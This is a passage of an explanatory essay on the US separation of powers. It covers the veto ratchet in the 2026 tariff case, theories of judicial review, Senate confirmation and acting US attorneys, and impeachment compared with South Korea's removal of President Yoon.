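For someone who values functional purity, the veto threat is worse than the formal veto. Montesquieu allowed the executive to reject laws but not to amend them, and a President who extracts a new clause by threatening a veto has in effect amended the bill. But Congress can always drop the bill, so a threat, unlike a true power to enact, cannot produce a law that the majority likes less than the existing one.

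Veto threats also give Congress a warning. According to The Durango Herald, the White House made none before Congress passed the two bills of 2025, and the vetoes surprised the sponsors, who had no chance to offer changes.

### The ratchet

Hamilton's self-defence argument for the veto concerned powers that the Constitution gives to the President. A veto can equally protect powers that Congress delegates to the President by statute.

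Tariffs are an example. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" importation. In 2025 Trump relied on that word to impose tariffs of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10 per cent on most Chinese goods, and later at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner. Small businesses and a group of states sued.

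When the Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked how Congress could ever get such a power back. He pointed out that Congress can hand over a power with a bare majority and the signature of a President who wants it, but would need a supermajority to reclaim it. He called this "a one-way ratchet" that slowly moves power from Congress to the President (Reason, 2025). Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same difficulty, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sounds skeptical of broad Trump tariff powers* (2025).

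The arithmetic, if every member votes, is as follows.

| | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress delegates a power | 218 | 51 | Signs |
| Congress recovers it with the President's agreement | 218 | 51 | Signs |
| Congress recovers it over a veto | 290 | 67 | Vetoes |
| Members needed to sustain the veto | 146, or | 34 | |

If the President opposes a bill to take back a power he holds, Congress needs 72 more votes in the House and 16 more in the Senate than a simple majority to enact it. He keeps the power if either 146 representatives or 34 senators support him. In practice, the Senate gap is usually smaller, because most bills already need 60 votes there to end debate.

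Gorsuch developed the argument in his Supreme Court concurrence in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A private employer can simply withdraw the authority of an agent who oversteps, but Congress cannot, because its agent, the President, may veto the withdrawal. Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, defends this reasoning and stresses that the President both receives the power and can veto its return.

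In 2019, both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency declaration that let Trump spend military funds on a border wall, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. He vetoed the resolution, the House failed to override him, and the emergency continued. A month later he vetoed a resolution to withdraw American forces from hostilities in Yemen, and the Senate failed to override that veto. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June, during the war with Iran, that no war powers resolution had ever overcome a veto. Both chambers then voted to halt that war by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. The White House replied that the resolution therefore had no legal force, according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*.

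In *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026) argue that Gorsuch exaggerated. They agree with Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in dissent that Congress "is not a helpless bystander", since it controls money, confirmations and investigations. They also list powers that Congress has recovered. In 1976 President Ford signed the National Emergencies Act, which ended four standing emergencies and had passed the House by 388 to 5. In 2023 Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, although the House vote of 229 to 197 fell far short of two thirds. In 2025 Trump signed a defence bill that repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war in Iraq.

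These examples mostly concern powers the President could do without. Biden had already announced that the Covid-19 emergency would end a month later, and the wars in Iraq had ended long before 2025. The evidence on spending is stronger. In 2011 Congress used a bill that kept the government funded to limit transfers of prisoners from Guantánamo Bay. President Obama thought the limits intruded on his authority, but he signed the bill to avoid a lapse in funding. Such limits need renewal, however, and work only if Congress will risk a shutdown. In 2026 Democrats held up money for the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days to win changes in immigration enforcement, but the bill that ended the lapse contained none of them.

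Gorsuch's ratchet therefore holds for a power that a President is using and wants to keep, though it is not strictly one-way. Congress could avoid it by writing an expiry date into the grant, so that a President who wanted to keep the power would need majorities in both chambers to renew it. Under a section of the Trade Act of 1974, for example, the President can impose an import surcharge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days, after which only Congress can extend it. Emergencies under IEEPA also lapse after a year, but the President can renew them himself.

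When Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, it tried to protect itself by letting a simple majority of both chambers end an emergency, and with it the President's powers under the act, without his signature. The Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983.

The veto gives defenders of strict separation a good argument against blending functions. When Congress lets the executive make rules, the veto makes that delegation hard to undo, so one departure from strict separation entrenches another. Their remedy is to forbid Congress to delegate lawmaking at all. But someone has to enforce that ban when Congress and the President both want the delegation, and the obvious candidate is a court with the power to set statutes aside.

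### Judicial review as ordinary judging

An American court cannot review a statute on its own initiative. Someone harmed by the law must sue, or a defendant must argue that the law used against him is invalid. A judge who finds that the statute conflicts with the Constitution decides the case as if the statute did not exist. The losing side can appeal, and if the Supreme Court agrees with the judge, every other court must follow its ruling. The text stays in the statute book, but no court will enforce it.

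Chief Justice John Marshall presented judicial review as ordinary legal work in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). President John Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace just before leaving office, but nobody delivered the signed commission, and James Madison, the new secretary of state, withheld it. Marbury asked the Supreme Court directly to order its delivery, relying on a 1789 statute that, as Marshall read it, let such cases start there. Marshall agreed that Marbury had a right to his commission. But the Constitution lists the few kinds of case that can begin in the Supreme Court, and this was not one of them, so the Court could not follow both the statute and the Constitution.

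Marshall reasoned that judges decide cases according to law, so they must work out what the law means and choose between laws that conflict. Because the Constitution is the higher law, they must follow it and disregard a statute that conflicts with it. On this account, a judge who sets aside a statute does the same thing as a judge who must apply one of two contradictory traffic regulations. The judge is not legislating, so even a strict believer in separation has no reason to object.

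Hamilton had made much the same argument in *The Federalist 78* (1788). When two statutes conflict, courts prefer the later one, because the legislature may change its mind. Between a statute and the Constitution, they must prefer the Constitution, because it comes from the people, and legislators are only the people's agents. He denied that this put judges above legislators, since it assumed only "that the power of the people is superior to both". He also thought the courts were the weakest branch, because they had "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment" and depended on the executive to carry out their decisions.

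In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the legal scholar Alexander Bickel identified a gap in Marshall's argument. People can agree that the Constitution outranks a statute and still disagree about who should decide whether the two conflict. Members of Congress also swear to support the Constitution, and when they pass a statute they have usually judged it to be valid. A court could accept that judgement, as French courts had to do after the Revolution. The gap is easy to miss in *Marbury* because the disputed clause concerned the Court's own jurisdiction, which a court can hardly avoid deciding for itself.

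After *Marbury*, the Supreme Court did not hold another act of Congress unconstitutional until *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in 1857, when it ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. It has struck down acts of Congress much more often since, but the total was still below two hundred in the mid-2010s. Presidents have vetoed far more bills, but the Court's rulings are harder to reverse. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but to overturn the Court's reading of the Constitution it needs an amendment, which three quarters of the states must also ratify.

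### Kelsen's negative legislator

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who helped draft his country's 1920 constitution, thought that a court with the power to annul statutes was a legislative body. He argued in a 1928 essay on how courts protect constitutions that enacting a statute creates a general rule and annulling one ends that rule for everyone, so annulment is the same kind of act in reverse. He called such a court a "negative legislator".

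Austria's institutions fitted this theory. Ordinary judges could not set aside statutes, and only a separate Constitutional Court could annul them. Parliament elected the court's members, which Kelsen thought made sense because they would share in parliament's work. Governments could bring a statute before the court without waiting for a lawsuit. The court could also postpone an annulment to give parliament time to write a replacement.

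Kelsen thought that annulling a law differed in part from enacting one, because a legislature chooses its policies fairly freely, whereas the court has to apply the constitution. He saw that this difference depends on how precise the constitution is, and he warned against including vague words such as "justice" or "equality", which could let judges replace parliament's view of justice with their own.

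Kelsen's reading describes the effects of American judicial review better than Marshall's does. Although a court in theory decides only the case in front of it, other courts follow the Supreme Court, so a statute it has held invalid in practice loses its effect for everybody. Kelsen noted this in a 1942 comparison of the two systems.

Marshall's reading fits the way American courts work. They need a real dispute, must give legal reasons, and cannot take up a statute merely because they dislike it. But the reading fits some constitutional provisions much better than others. The Constitution requires a President to be at least 35, and a judge who enforced that rule against a statute admitting younger candidates would be doing ordinary judicial work. Deciding whether a statute denies people "the equal protection of the laws" leaves a judge far more choice, so Kelsen's warning applies.

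A court that strikes out only part of a statute may do more than Kelsen's label suggests. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulatory agency, from dismissal by the President. The commission kept its powers to make and enforce rules but lost its independence, a combination that Congress had never enacted. Partial annulment is hard to distinguish from amending a law, which Montesquieu counted as enacting.

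Judicial review thus resembles judging in its procedure and lawmaking in its result, and it moves closer to lawmaking as the constitutional text gets vaguer. A defender of strict separation who accepts this could still deny ordinary judges the power to annul statutes, as France eventually did. Its 1958 constitution set up a Constitutional Council outside the regular courts, and litigants could not have a statute referred to it until 2010.

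### Who restrains the judges

An Antifederalist who wrote as "Brutus" warned of the danger before Hamilton published his defence. In his fifteenth essay, of March 1788, he observed that the Constitution gave American judges the secure tenure of British judges without the same limits. In Britain the House of Lords could correct the courts' judgments, and no judge could declare an act of Parliament void. American judges, he wrote, would be "independent of the people, of the legislature, and of every power under heaven". He argued that voters could remove legislators who misread the Constitution but would have no lawful remedy against judges who did. In an earlier essay he had predicted that the courts would enlarge federal power and "mould the government, into almost any shape they please".

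Brutus was right that the other branches would have no direct remedy against the Court's rulings, but less accurate in predicting that the Court would drive the growth of federal power. Federal power did grow with the Court's approval, but Congress and Presidents usually took the initiative, and in 1935 and 1936 the Court struck down important parts of President Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme. The other branches still have some influence over the Court, because Presidents choose new justices and Congress can change the number of seats and much of the Court's jurisdiction.

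Waldron objects to judicial review even where judges behave well. His 2006 article *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* concerns courts that can refuse to apply a statute because it violates rights. He limits the argument to societies with a working democratic legislature and decent courts, where most citizens care about rights but disagree in good faith about what those rights are.

Waldron argues that under these conditions there is no reason to expect courts to make better decisions than legislatures. Judges spend much of their effort on texts, precedents and their own authority to decide, while legislators can discuss the moral question directly. He compares the British parliamentary debates on abortion in the 1960s with the Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), and finds that the legislators dealt more fully with the moral arguments on both sides. He also considers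 judicial review a less fair procedure, because citizens have an equal say in electing legislators but almost none in choosing judges. Moving a decision to a court does not avoid majority rule, because judges also settle their disagreements by voting.

Richard Fallon replied in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008) that a law that violates a fundamental right is usually a worse mistake than the loss of a permissible law. If so, it makes sense to require two bodies that look at the question differently to agree, and to let either of them block the law. He does not claim that judges are wiser than legislators. His argument is a general defence of powers to prevent, and it resembles Hamilton's willingness to lose some good bills.

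Fallon's argument works best when a law sets the government against an individual, as in detention without trial. It is weaker when both sides have rights at stake. A court that strikes down a minimum-wage law to protect freedom of contract, as the Supreme Court did in 1923, may leave workers worse protected than the legislature intended. Waldron acknowledges that his own argument does not cover places where his four conditions fail, such as those where a minority cannot vote and so has little reason to trust the legislature.

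### Courts without the last word

Canada and the United Kingdom let judges review statutes but leave the final decision to legislators. Under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms of 1982, courts can strike down laws. But Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare, by an ordinary majority, that a law will operate "notwithstanding" certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and equality. The declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, so an election normally comes before the renewal. In 2019, Quebec used this clause to protect a law that bars some public employees, such as teachers and police officers, from wearing religious symbols at work, before any court had ruled on the law. In 2021, a judge found that the law seriously infringed rights but upheld most of it because of the clause.

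British judges have no power to stop a statute. The Human Rights Act of 1998 requires them to interpret statutes compatibly with human rights as far as they can. If they cannot, the higher courts may declare the statute incompatible, but it stays in force. In December 2004 the highest court made such a declaration against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The government did not have to release anyone, but in March 2005 Parliament replaced the detention law with restrictions on suspects' movements and contacts. A Scottish court's 2007 declaration against the ban on voting by convicted prisoners had much less effect, and Parliament did not repeal the ban.

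Both systems answer part of Waldron's complaint, since elected legislators can have the final say. They also weaken the protection that Fallon wants, most obviously for unpopular groups such as prisoners. The British system is easier to reconcile with a strict separation of functions, because a declaration of incompatibility does not end any general rule, so even on Kelsen's definition the judges have not legislated.

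### The reach of American courts since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Federal judges in three states blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that such universal injunctions probably exceed the authority Congress has given federal courts. A judge may give complete relief to the people who sued, but may not stop the government from applying the policy to everyone else. The justices did not decide whether the order was lawful.

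Barrett wrote for the majority that federal courts "do not exercise general oversight of the Executive Branch" but resolve particular cases. This is close to Marshall's picture of judicial review. A court order that protects everyone looks more like Kelsen's annulment, and the majority rejected it partly for that reason. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could now enforce an unlawful policy against people who lacked the means to sue. The ruling left other routes open, including class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Within two weeks, a judge in New Hampshire had allowed one and blocked the executive order for a nationwide class of children.

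In February 2026 the Court ruled in Learning Resources, again by six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling left the statute intact and stopped only the President's actions under it. The six agreed that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax. Three of them, Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive must show clear authority from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power. Justice Elena Kagan and two others reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The ratchet argument appears in Gorsuch's concurrence, which no other justice joined.

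Gorsuch's argument for the doctrine depends on Congress being able to correct an overly narrow reading of a statute more easily than an overly broad one. If a court reads a statute too narrowly, Congress can pass a clearer one by simple majorities, and the President will gladly sign it. Undoing an overly broad reading may take two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A cautious judge would therefore prefer to err on the narrow side.

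Barrett has doubts about using the doctrine this way. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, she asks why judges should "get in the way" of a grant of power that the Constitution allows Congress to make. Judges who demand unusual clarity may block a delegation that Congress intended. Dreeben and colleagues add that judges are poorly placed to predict whether Congress could recover a power, since this depends on elections, budgets and party loyalty. Their objection is strong if judges estimate the odds case by case, but weaker against a fixed rule based on the two-thirds requirement, which does not change with political conditions. However, they regard that requirement as an imperfect guide too.

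The ruling may also change less than the size of the tariffs suggests. Kavanaugh listed five other statutes that let a President impose tariffs, and he predicted that the decision would not greatly restrict presidential tariff authority. But those statutes give a President less freedom than IEEPA would have, because they have conditions that it lacked, such as investigations, findings of injury or time limits. The Court also did not say whether or how the government should return the billions of dollars it had already collected from importers.

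## How Senate consent and impeachment control who holds office

Senate consent and impeachment control who holds office, while the veto and judicial review stop particular decisions. The Senate can keep someone out of an office, and the House and Senate together can remove an official, but neither step cancels anything the official has done. If the Senate removed a defence secretary for ordering an illegal attack, his other orders would stay in force until his successor changed them.

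Pete Hegseth, defence secretary in Trump's second term, has faced both a close Senate confirmation vote and an attempt to impeach him. In January 2025 the Senate split 50 to 50 on his nomination, and the Vice President broke the tie to confirm him. In November 2026 the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against him to a committee. That vote effectively ended the attempt, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026).

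### From nomination to vote

Article II lets the President nominate ambassadors, Supreme Court justices and other senior officers, but appointing them requires the Senate's consent. Congress may exempt "inferior officers" from this requirement. About 1,300 civilian posts still need consent, including those of the US attorneys, who run federal prosecutions around the country.

The President sends the Senate a nomination. A committee looks into the nominee's record and finances, usually questions the nominee at a public hearing, and votes on whether to recommend confirmation. In the full Senate, a majority must vote to end debate and then to confirm the nominee. Ending debate once took 60 votes, so a large minority could block a nominee, but the Senate dropped that rule for most posts in 2013 and for the Supreme Court in 2017. If senators never vote, the nomination lapses.

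By custom, the Senate Judiciary Committee does not normally act on a US attorney nominee unless both senators from the state where the nominee would serve agree. One senator can therefore block a nominee whom a majority would have confirmed.

### Hamilton's silent check

Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 76* (1788) that one person chooses officials better than an assembly does, because a President takes the blame for a bad choice while members of an assembly trade posts with one another. He still supported requiring the Senate's consent, which he expected to have "a powerful, though in general a silent operation". A President who had to submit his choice to an independent body would be "ashamed and afraid" to propose people whose only merit was that they came from his state, had personal ties to him, or would do whatever he wanted.

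Hamilton expected the Senate to reject few nominees, because senators could not be sure that the next one would suit them better and a refusal would embarrass both the candidate and the President.

The Senate has rarely rejected nominees. Up to the start of Trump's second term, it had voted down nine cabinet nominees, most recently John Tower in 1989. Of the 165 Supreme Court nominations presidents made up to 2022, the Senate confirmed 128 and rejected eleven in a final vote. The other 26 lapsed or were withdrawn. Some of the lapses were effectively rejections. In 2016 the Republican majority refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, whom President Obama had nominated ten months before leaving office.

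These figures fit Hamilton's prediction, but they would look similar if the Senate approved almost everyone without much thought. Withdrawals are better evidence of deterrence. In November 2024 Matt Gaetz withdrew as Trump's choice for attorney general eight days after Trump announced it, because too many Republican senators opposed him. Even so, the announcement suggests that Trump was neither ashamed nor afraid to propose him. The strongest evidence that the consent requirement constrains Presidents is probably their efforts to avoid it.

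### Recess appointments and *Noel Canning*

The Constitution lets the President fill vacancies without the Senate's consent during "the recess of the Senate," through commissions that expire at the end of the Senate's next session. This made sense when senators spent months away from the capital. Later Presidents also used this power to appoint people the Senate was resisting. Bill Clinton made 139 recess appointments and George W. Bush made 171.

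From 2007 the Senate often avoided long recesses by holding a session every three days, which one senator might open and close within a minute. In January 2012 President Obama decided that these sessions did not interrupt a recess and appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions. When the Board ruled against Noel Canning, a soft-drink bottler, the company argued that three of the Board's five members held office illegally.

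All nine justices agreed with the company in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five of them, held that the Senate is in session when it says it is, as long as its rules allow it to do business. Obama had therefore made the appointments during a three-day break, and Breyer considered any break of less than ten days normally too short. The other four justices would have allowed recess appointments only during breaks between the Senate's formal sessions, and only for vacancies that arose during those breaks.

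Breyer's reading preserved more of the President's recess appointment power in principle, but the Senate can block its use by holding brief sessions twice a week. The House can block it too, because neither chamber may adjourn for more than three days without the other's agreement. No President made a recess appointment in the decade after the decision.

### Acting officials and the US attorneys

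Congress allows temporary appointments so that the work of a vacant office can continue. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the office's "first assistant" takes over automatically, but the President may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency. An acting official may usually serve for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending. A separate statute also lets the Attorney General appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's federal judges may choose one.

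In 2025 the Trump administration used the first statute to get around the time limit in the second. Sutherland (2026), in *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight*, describes a case in Nevada. Sigal Chattah became interim US attorney there in April. In July, just before her 120 days ran out, she resigned, and the administration appointed her as first assistant in the same office. She then took over as acting US attorney, and the Nevada judges had no vacancy to fill.

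Three appeals courts have rejected such arrangements. In December 2025 the Third Circuit ruled against Alina Habba, formerly Trump's personal lawyer, in New Jersey. In the Nevada case, *USA v. Jackson*, Judge Eric Miller (2026), a Trump appointee, held that automatic succession applies only to a first assistant who already had that job when the vacancy arose. Four days later the Second Circuit (2026) held that John Sarcone had not validly served as acting US attorney in northern New York, where he had issued subpoenas to the state attorney general's office. Courts also found temporary US attorneys serving illegally in Los Angeles and Virginia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Asks Full Third Circuit to Allow Habba Appointment*.

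The Virginia ruling had the largest effect. Lindsey Halligan, another of Trump's former lawyers, obtained indictments in 2025 against James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. A judge dismissed both because the 120 days had run out under Halligan's predecessor. When the government appealed, two of the three judges at the hearing appeared to agree that her improper appointment doomed the cases, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

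In September 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to take up the matter in *United States v. Office of the New York State Attorney General*, a petition by Sauer, Duva and colleagues. One of the petition's two questions is whether someone who becomes first assistant after the vacancy arises may serve as the acting officer. The act's text gives the government some support, since it does not say when the first assistant must have started. But on the government's reading, the Attorney General could bring in an outsider as first assistant to any vacant US attorney's office, and the act's limits on whom the President may choose would have little effect.

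The other question is whether a person who cannot be the acting officer may still receive all the duties that the law allows others to perform. If so, the administration could let someone run an office indefinitely under a lesser title. The Supreme Court's docket in *United States v. Jackson* (2026) shows a petition in the Nevada case as well, which the defendants answered on 2 November. Later that month, Sheehan (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* that the Court might soon decide whether Chattah could keep running the office.

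In several of these states, the obstacle was the custom that gives home-state senators a veto. Nevada's and New Jersey's senators are Democrats who opposed Trump's choices, and the full Senate never voted on those choices. But the Constitution lets the Senate make its own rules, and the Republican majority kept this custom.

Criminal defendants and the target of a subpoena brought these cases, not the Senate, whose consent the administration had avoided. Hamilton's silent check failed because, although the prospect of a refusal discouraged Trump from pressing the nominations, the nominees got the jobs anyway.

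### Confirmation in groups

In September 2025 the Senate also made confirmation easier. Democrats had insisted on a separate recorded vote for each of Trump's civilian nominees, which used up much of the Senate's time. Republicans changed the practice by a simple majority so that one vote could confirm a whole list. The Senate approved 48 nominees together on 18 September and 107 on 7 October, each time by 51 to 47. Cabinet secretaries and judges still receive individual votes.

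The average confirmation took about two months under President Reagan and about six under Biden, and a slow Senate gives Presidents a reason to rely on acting officials. Voting on nominees in groups addresses the delay, but a senator who objects to one ambassador must now vote against everyone on the list. Committees still examine nominees one at a time, so the deterrent to poor nominations that Hamilton described now depends mostly on them.

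### Appointing without removing

In *The Federalist 77* (1788), Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint" officials, which would prevent a new President from replacing everyone at once. The First Congress decided otherwise in 1789, when it accepted Madison's argument that removal is part of the executive power.

Congress tried to reverse this in 1867 with the Tenure of Office Act, which required the Senate's consent to dismiss most officers. President Andrew Johnson defied the act by dismissing his secretary of war, Edwin Stanton. The House impeached him for it, and the Senate came one vote short of convicting him. The Supreme Court has since sided with Johnson, and in *Slaughter* it added that Congress may not "saddle" a President with officials "with whom he cannot work".

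The Senate's formal say over an executive officer ends when it confirms him. The President can dismiss a confirmed official at once and may try to appoint an acting replacement, though lawyers disagree about whether the Vacancies Act applies when the President has fired the official. Congress can legally remove an official only by impeachment.

### Charge and trial

The House impeaches an official by approving written charges, called articles of impeachment, by a simple majority. The Constitution allows impeachment for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors" and does not define the last phrase. Members of the House then act as prosecutors in the Senate trial. The Chief Justice presides if the President is on trial.

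Conviction on any article requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present and removes the official from office. The Senate can then vote by simple majority to bar him from future office. It cannot fine or imprison him, but prosecutors may charge him separately in an ordinary court.

Most impeachment attempts never reach a trial. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, first tried to force a vote on impeaching Hegseth in September 2026, over the war with Iran among other things. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, sent the House home early, and the resolution expired. The November vote ended Massie's second attempt. Attempts against Trump have also failed. In September the House blocked one with Democratic help, and some Democrats complained privately that the effort distracted from the party's message (Solender, 2026, *House quashes another Trump impeachment push with Dem help*).

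### Why the Senate tries impeachments

In *The Federalist 65* (1788), Hamilton described impeachable offences as abuses of public trust, whose prosecution would divide the country into friends and enemies of the accused. He warned that the verdict might depend more on the strength of the parties than on the evidence. He still favored trial by the Senate, mainly because he thought the alternatives were worse.

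Hamilton doubted that the Supreme Court's justices would have the courage or public standing to clear someone whom the people's representatives had accused. This worry is surprising now because he assumed that acquittal would be the difficult verdict. He also thought that the Court had too few members. No precise law defines the offences and no jury stands between judge and accused, so the court of impeachment has a great deal of discretion, and he wanted many people to share it.

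His other objection concerned the later criminal trial. If the justices had already removed an official, they might also decide whether he should lose his life or fortune, and they would be inclined to repeat their first conclusion. Having the Chief Justice preside was a compromise that brought in some judicial experience without this problem. Hamilton also rejected a separate court, because a permanent one would cost too much and one made up of state officials would take too long to assemble.

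In *The Federalist 66*, Hamilton answered the objection that Senate impeachment trials mixed legislative and judicial functions partly by pointing to New York, where many of the critics lived. That state's highest court consisted of its senate, the chancellor and the supreme court judges, and senators far outnumbered the judges. He argued that the federal plan protected the accused by having one chamber accuse and the other judge, and by requiring a two-thirds vote to convict.

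The Pennsylvania minority had asked who would try the senators. Hamilton conceded that two thirds of the Senate would never punish themselves for approving a corrupt treaty, just as a majority of the House would never impeach itself for passing a bad law. He thought legislators needed this freedom to make decisions together, but he trusted the Senate to punish a few ringleaders if the public was angry enough.

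### The federal record

USAFacts' *How many Americans have been impeached?* (2026) counts 22 impeachments of 21 people up to 10 November 2026. The outcomes below come from the U.S. House's *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives*.

| Office | Impeachments | Convicted | Acquitted | Resigned before a verdict | Charges dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
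| Presidents | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cabinet secretaries | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Senators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

In impeachment trials, the Senate has convicted only judges. One reason is that judges hold office for life and usually cannot be removed any other way. Harry Claiborne, a federal judge in Nevada, kept his office after a criminal court convicted him of tax offences, until the Senate removed him in 1986. By contrast, a President can dismiss a cabinet secretary, and voters can decline to re-elect a President.

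Two thirds is also a very high threshold when the accused leads a party, since senators mostly vote with their party. In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump of inciting the attack on the Capitol, ten short of the 67 required. The table omits one important success. Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974 because he expected the House to impeach him and the Senate to convict him.

### South Korea and the removal of President Yoon

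Under South Korea's 1987 constitution, the National Assembly impeaches officials and the Constitutional Court, which is separate from the ordinary courts, decides whether to remove them. Most impeachments need a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, but impeaching a president takes two thirds. An impeached official is suspended immediately. The president appoints the court's nine justices, but the Assembly selects three of them and the chief justice of the Supreme Court selects another three.

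In South Korea, six Constitutional Court justices must agree to remove an impeached official. The constitution requires that the official broke the law in the course of official duties, and the Court has added that the violation must be serious enough to justify removal. In 2004 it found that President Roh Moo-hyun had broken election law but left him in office.

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the Assembly. Within hours, 190 members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it. An attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December when most of his party walked out. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. At least twelve members of his own party voted for impeachment.

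The Court had only six justices because the three seats the Assembly fills were empty, so one dissent would have kept Yoon in office. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, the acting president, refused to appoint the Assembly's choices, and the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement appointed two of the three. On 4 April 2025, after eleven hearings, the eight justices unanimously removed Yoon. They held that there had been no emergency to justify martial law and that he had used soldiers to obstruct the Assembly. Voters elected a new president on 3 June.

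### Should legislators try cases?

A believer in strict separation can accept a legislature bringing charges, because accusing someone does not decide the case. Letting it reach the verdict is much harder to accept, because that is judicial work and senators do it under conditions no court would allow. They need not give reasons, and they may have a stake in the result. In 1868 Senator Benjamin Wade, who would have become President if the Senate had removed Andrew Johnson, voted to convict. Many of the senators who tried Trump in 2021 had fled from the crowd he was accused of inciting.

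The usual argument against having judges try impeachments is that they depend on the people they would be trying, since the President nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The argument is stronger when the accused is a judge, as in 15 of the 22 federal impeachments, because judges would be trying their own colleagues. In 1993 the Supreme Court refused to review the Senate trial of Walter Nixon, a judge removed for perjury. Nixon had objected that a committee heard the evidence instead of the full Senate. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that impeachment is the legislature's only check on judges, so judges should not have final authority over it.

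The reply is weaker for presidents. Justices with secure tenure sometimes rule against the president who appointed them. In July 1974 three of Nixon's appointees joined a unanimous decision ordering him to hand over recordings of his conversations, and he resigned sixteen days later. In South Korea, a justice Yoon had chosen voted to remove him. The greater weakness there was that Yoon's prime minister could leave seats on the Constitutional Court empty, which almost let the president's side decide how many votes it needed to keep him in office.

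South Korea also avoids the problem Hamilton saw in having the same judges try an official twice. The Constitutional Court decided only whether Yoon should keep his office, and a different court tried him for insurrection. Hamilton thought a separate tribunal for impeachments would be too expensive, but it adds little expense in a country that already has a constitutional court.

South Korea's design mixes functions less than the American one. South Korea has also removed two presidents, Park Geun-hye in 2017 and Yoon in 2025, while no American president has been removed by conviction. But the court did not make removal possible, since Korean legislators still needed a two-thirds majority to impeach. The 57 per cent of senators who voted to convict Trump would not have been enough in Seoul. The court adds a second test, which protects the accused, and a reasoned judgment, which may help the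 president's supporters accept the result, as Yoon's party did.

The Korean design is riskier for officials below the president. Because impeachment suspends an official at once, a bare majority of the Assembly can keep a minister from working for months without proving any wrongdoing. In 2023 it impeached the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, over the government's response to a fatal crowd crush, and he was suspended for 167 days before the Court unanimously cleared him. In the United States, the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, kept working after the House impeached him in 2024, and the Senate dismissed the charges two months later. South Korea also lacks a good way to try its constitutional justices, because the other justices would decide the case if the Assembly impeached one.

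## Whether rival branches check each other when one party holds them

Six of the 22 federal impeachments concerned presidents or cabinet secretaries, and the opposing party controlled the House in all six. Madison's theory does not predict this. He expected office-holders to defend their branch because their own ambitions depended on its power, and on that view a House should sometimes turn against a president of its own party.

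### Loyalty to the branch and loyalty to the party

The border wall dispute of 2019 tested Madison's premise well because it concerned Congress's control of spending, one of its most valuable powers. Congress had refused most of the money Trump wanted for the wall, so he declared an emergency that let him take it from military funds. Even so, 41 of the 53 Republican senators and all but 13 of the House Republicans who voted opposed ending the emergency. House Democrats were no more consistent. In 2023, 197 of them voted against ending Biden's Covid-19 emergency and 11 voted to end it, although about 20 Democratic senators later voted to end it. In *Separation of Powers? Or Separation of Parties?* (2021), an exchange on the website The Constitutionalist, one contributor treats such "situational constitutionalists" as a sign that the separation of powers has broken down.

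Madison's premise fits a president better than it fits a legislator. A president who gains a power uses it himself, while a senator who wins back a power for Congress shares it with 534 colleagues. If she defied a popular president to get it, she alone bears the anger of her party's voters.

Senators do defend powers they hold individually. In 2025 Trump urged Republican senators to abolish the rule that most bills need 60 votes to end debate, but they kept it. They also kept the custom that lets home-state senators block a nominee for US attorney. Both rules give a single senator more influence, and both will protect today's majority when it becomes the minority. This suggests Madison was right about ambition but overestimated how much members of a large assembly would see its power as their own.

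### Levinson and Pildes on the separation of parties

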